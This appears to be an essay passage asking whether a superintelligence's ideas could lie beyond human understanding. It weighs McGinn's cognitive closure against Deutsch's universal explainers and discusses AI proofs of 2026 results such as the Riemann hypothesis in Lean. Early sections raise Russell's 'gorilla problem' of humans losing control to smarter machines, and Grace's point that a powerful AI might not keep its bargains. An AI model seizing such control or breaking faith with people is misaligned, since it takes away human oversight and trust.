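Testimony can also be wrong, which is a bigger practical problem and one that biologists studying bats don't face. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right gave false reasons for their choice, and a model trained only on such reasons will learn people's mistaken theories about themselves. But models are also trained on reports of the experiments that exposed the shoppers' mistake, so they can learn to discount some of what people say.

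### The gorilla problem

People who compare the gap between AI and humans to the gap between humans and animals usually mean it as a warning. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that our fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. He thought such a machine might be as much smarter than an average person as that person is than a beetle or a worm. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep control of their own future in a world that contains much more intelligent machines.

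Russell's problem is about power, which doesn't depend on whether the weaker side understands the stronger. The people of a small country may understand exactly how a larger neighbour's army works and still lose to it. Similarly, being able to follow a superintelligence's every thought would not by itself make people safe. Understanding would help mainly if it came early enough for them to change the machine or decide not to build it.

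Ants are a worse comparison than gorillas. Katja Grace, who ran the survey of AI researchers, argued in a 2023 essay that people don't trade with ants largely because nobody can talk to them. If we could explain the job and offer sugar for it, ants could clean pipes and do other useful work in places too small for us. People and AI can already talk to each other, so they can explain things and make bargains, although that doesn't ensure a powerful AI would keep its side.

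### Truths that a mind can't reach

Some philosophers think the distance between AI and humans could include ideas that no explanation would get across to us. In 1989, Colin McGinn named this possibility "cognitive closure". A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and humans may grasp things that a monkey can't. A property is no less real because some creature can't understand it. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

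The linguist Noam Chomsky used a similar example. Rats can learn to run many mazes, but they apparently can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. More practice doesn't help, because they lack the concept. Humans evolved too, so it would be surprising if we had no such limits.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered that rats and monkeys can't even understand the questions they fail to answer, whereas people can ask about consciousness. That is a real difference, but someone can understand a question without being able to understand its answer. A child can ask why the sky is blue years before she can follow an explanation in terms of scattered light. She will be able to follow it when she is older, but McGinn claims that our species will never be able to understand the answers to some questions.

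### Whether people are universal explainers

David Deutsch denies that any such limit exists. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. He bases this on what he calls a jump to universality, in which a small change takes a system from a limited range to an unlimited one. Tallies and Roman numerals keep needing more marks or new symbols as numbers grow, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks human creativity made a similar jump, which chimpanzees never made, and that there is no further level to jump to.

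Deutsch also relies on the universality of computers, since a person with pencil and paper could in principle run any program that a computer can. If a greater mind is also a kind of computer, it can differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can add both with machines. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes him as saying that he expects AI to arrive by such a jump, and that a chatbot gets no closer to it by getting better at "pretending to think".

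The argument about computers is not enough to establish Deutsch's claim, which is about creating and grasping explanations. Nobody has proved a theorem about those abilities comparable to the theorems about computers. Searle in his room could run a program for speaking Chinese without understanding Chinese, and someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might likewise not understand its ideas.

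"Only speed and memory" can also cover an enormous difference. By Cotra's estimate, a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. A person who did one operation a second with pencil and paper would need

$$10^{15} \text{ seconds} \approx 32 \text{ million years}$$

to work through a single second of such thinking. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection, that all general-purpose computers are universal in theory but far from equally capable in practice. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that a limit on memory puts a ceiling on which theories a person can entertain, and that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it. The commenter grants that AIs are finite too, though their limits may be less restrictive.

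Deutsch can reply that good explanations make thoughts shorter. Large numbers are much easier to multiply in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, and an idea that once took a treatise to explain can later be stated in a line. This is how people came to understand quantum mechanics despite their small working memories.

But some short theorems have only unimaginably long proofs. If there were a computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, given the length of the theorem, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. No program can decide this for formal systems that include basic arithmetic, so there is no such limit. Adding new axioms makes some of these proofs short, but the larger system also has short theorems with only very long proofs.

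A superintelligence would be finite too, so it couldn't reach most of those theorems either. But it could still work out many truths that people couldn't, even if the two minds didn't differ in kind. Deutsch's argument would then be correct but offer people little comfort, and McGinn's would give the wrong reason for why those truths are beyond them.

Humanity's record in science doesn't settle the matter either. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The scientific record similarly includes only what people have managed to understand, and they wouldn't necessarily notice what they had missed.

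### How people have coped with AI's proofs

The mathematics of 2026 tests this better, because it includes results that AI found first and people then tried to understand. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She said its proof read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and had many unclear passages.

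Some later proofs soon became clearer. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage over ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random data. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an internal Claude model. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts had already worked through and understood the proof, and that four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition. Aaronson hadn't yet understood the proof but hoped to.

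The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went even faster. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted their own versions, which were simpler but did not match the best numerical result. Less than a month later, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

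Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then produced an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. So people understood the result partly because AI helped to explain it. That counts against the comparison with chimpanzees more than for it, because humans have never taught chimpanzees complexity theory.

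These cases are good evidence that the AI of 2026 is within reach of human understanding, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence. People posed all these problems in human concepts, and AI learned its mathematics from human papers. The results that experts understand first are also likely to be the easiest to understand.

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been harder to understand. Levent Alpöge released it as 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, with no paper to explain it. He first said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Alpöge thinks most of the length is unnecessary.

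Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed within a day that the code proves the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers accepted it, so an error in any one checker can't explain the result. But in *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

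A written explanation alongside the code wouldn't always solve the problem. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Someone who understood the written proof would still not know why the checker had accepted the Lean proof.

### What a proof nobody could follow would show

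If nobody ever manages to follow the Riemann proof, that alone won't show that its ideas are beyond people. Each line follows from earlier ones by rules that people wrote. At one line a minute for eight hours a day, a reader would need

$$\frac{17{,}400{,}000}{60 \times 8 \times 365} \approx 99 \text{ years}$$

to get to the end. A hundred readers could share the work and finish in a year, but none of them would have the whole argument in mind.

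Proofs like this don't require a great mind. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a program to settle a puzzle about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up 200 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, but the program had only worked through a vast number of cases, and nobody thinks it understood something that people can't. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador suspects something similar about Claude's approach and compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's search through possible moves. Zador isn't a mathematician, but reports that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, the proof is an example of the difference in speed and memory that Deutsch allows.

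That difference could still leave people dependent on AI. If specialists took a week to understand each of the 372 results OpenAI released in a single day, they would need about seven years to get through them all. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask for answers and leave the reasons to someone else. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a proof people can understand lets them check a claim without trusting anyone. With a proof they can't read, they have to trust the checker and whoever wrote down the statement it checked.

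McGinn's kind of limit would need different evidence. Suppose an AI used a new concept to prove one theorem after another, and other AI systems learned the concept from it and used it too. Suppose also that the best mathematicians studied the concept for decades, with AI tutors and any notes they liked, and still couldn't use it to prove even an easy new result. They would then be like the rats in Chomsky's maze, which more time wouldn't help. If the mathematicians slowly improved instead, Deutsch's explanation would be better.

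Even decades of failure wouldn't be conclusive, because the teaching might be at fault. Elephants, for example, failed the mirror test until researchers gave them a mirror large enough to see themselves in.
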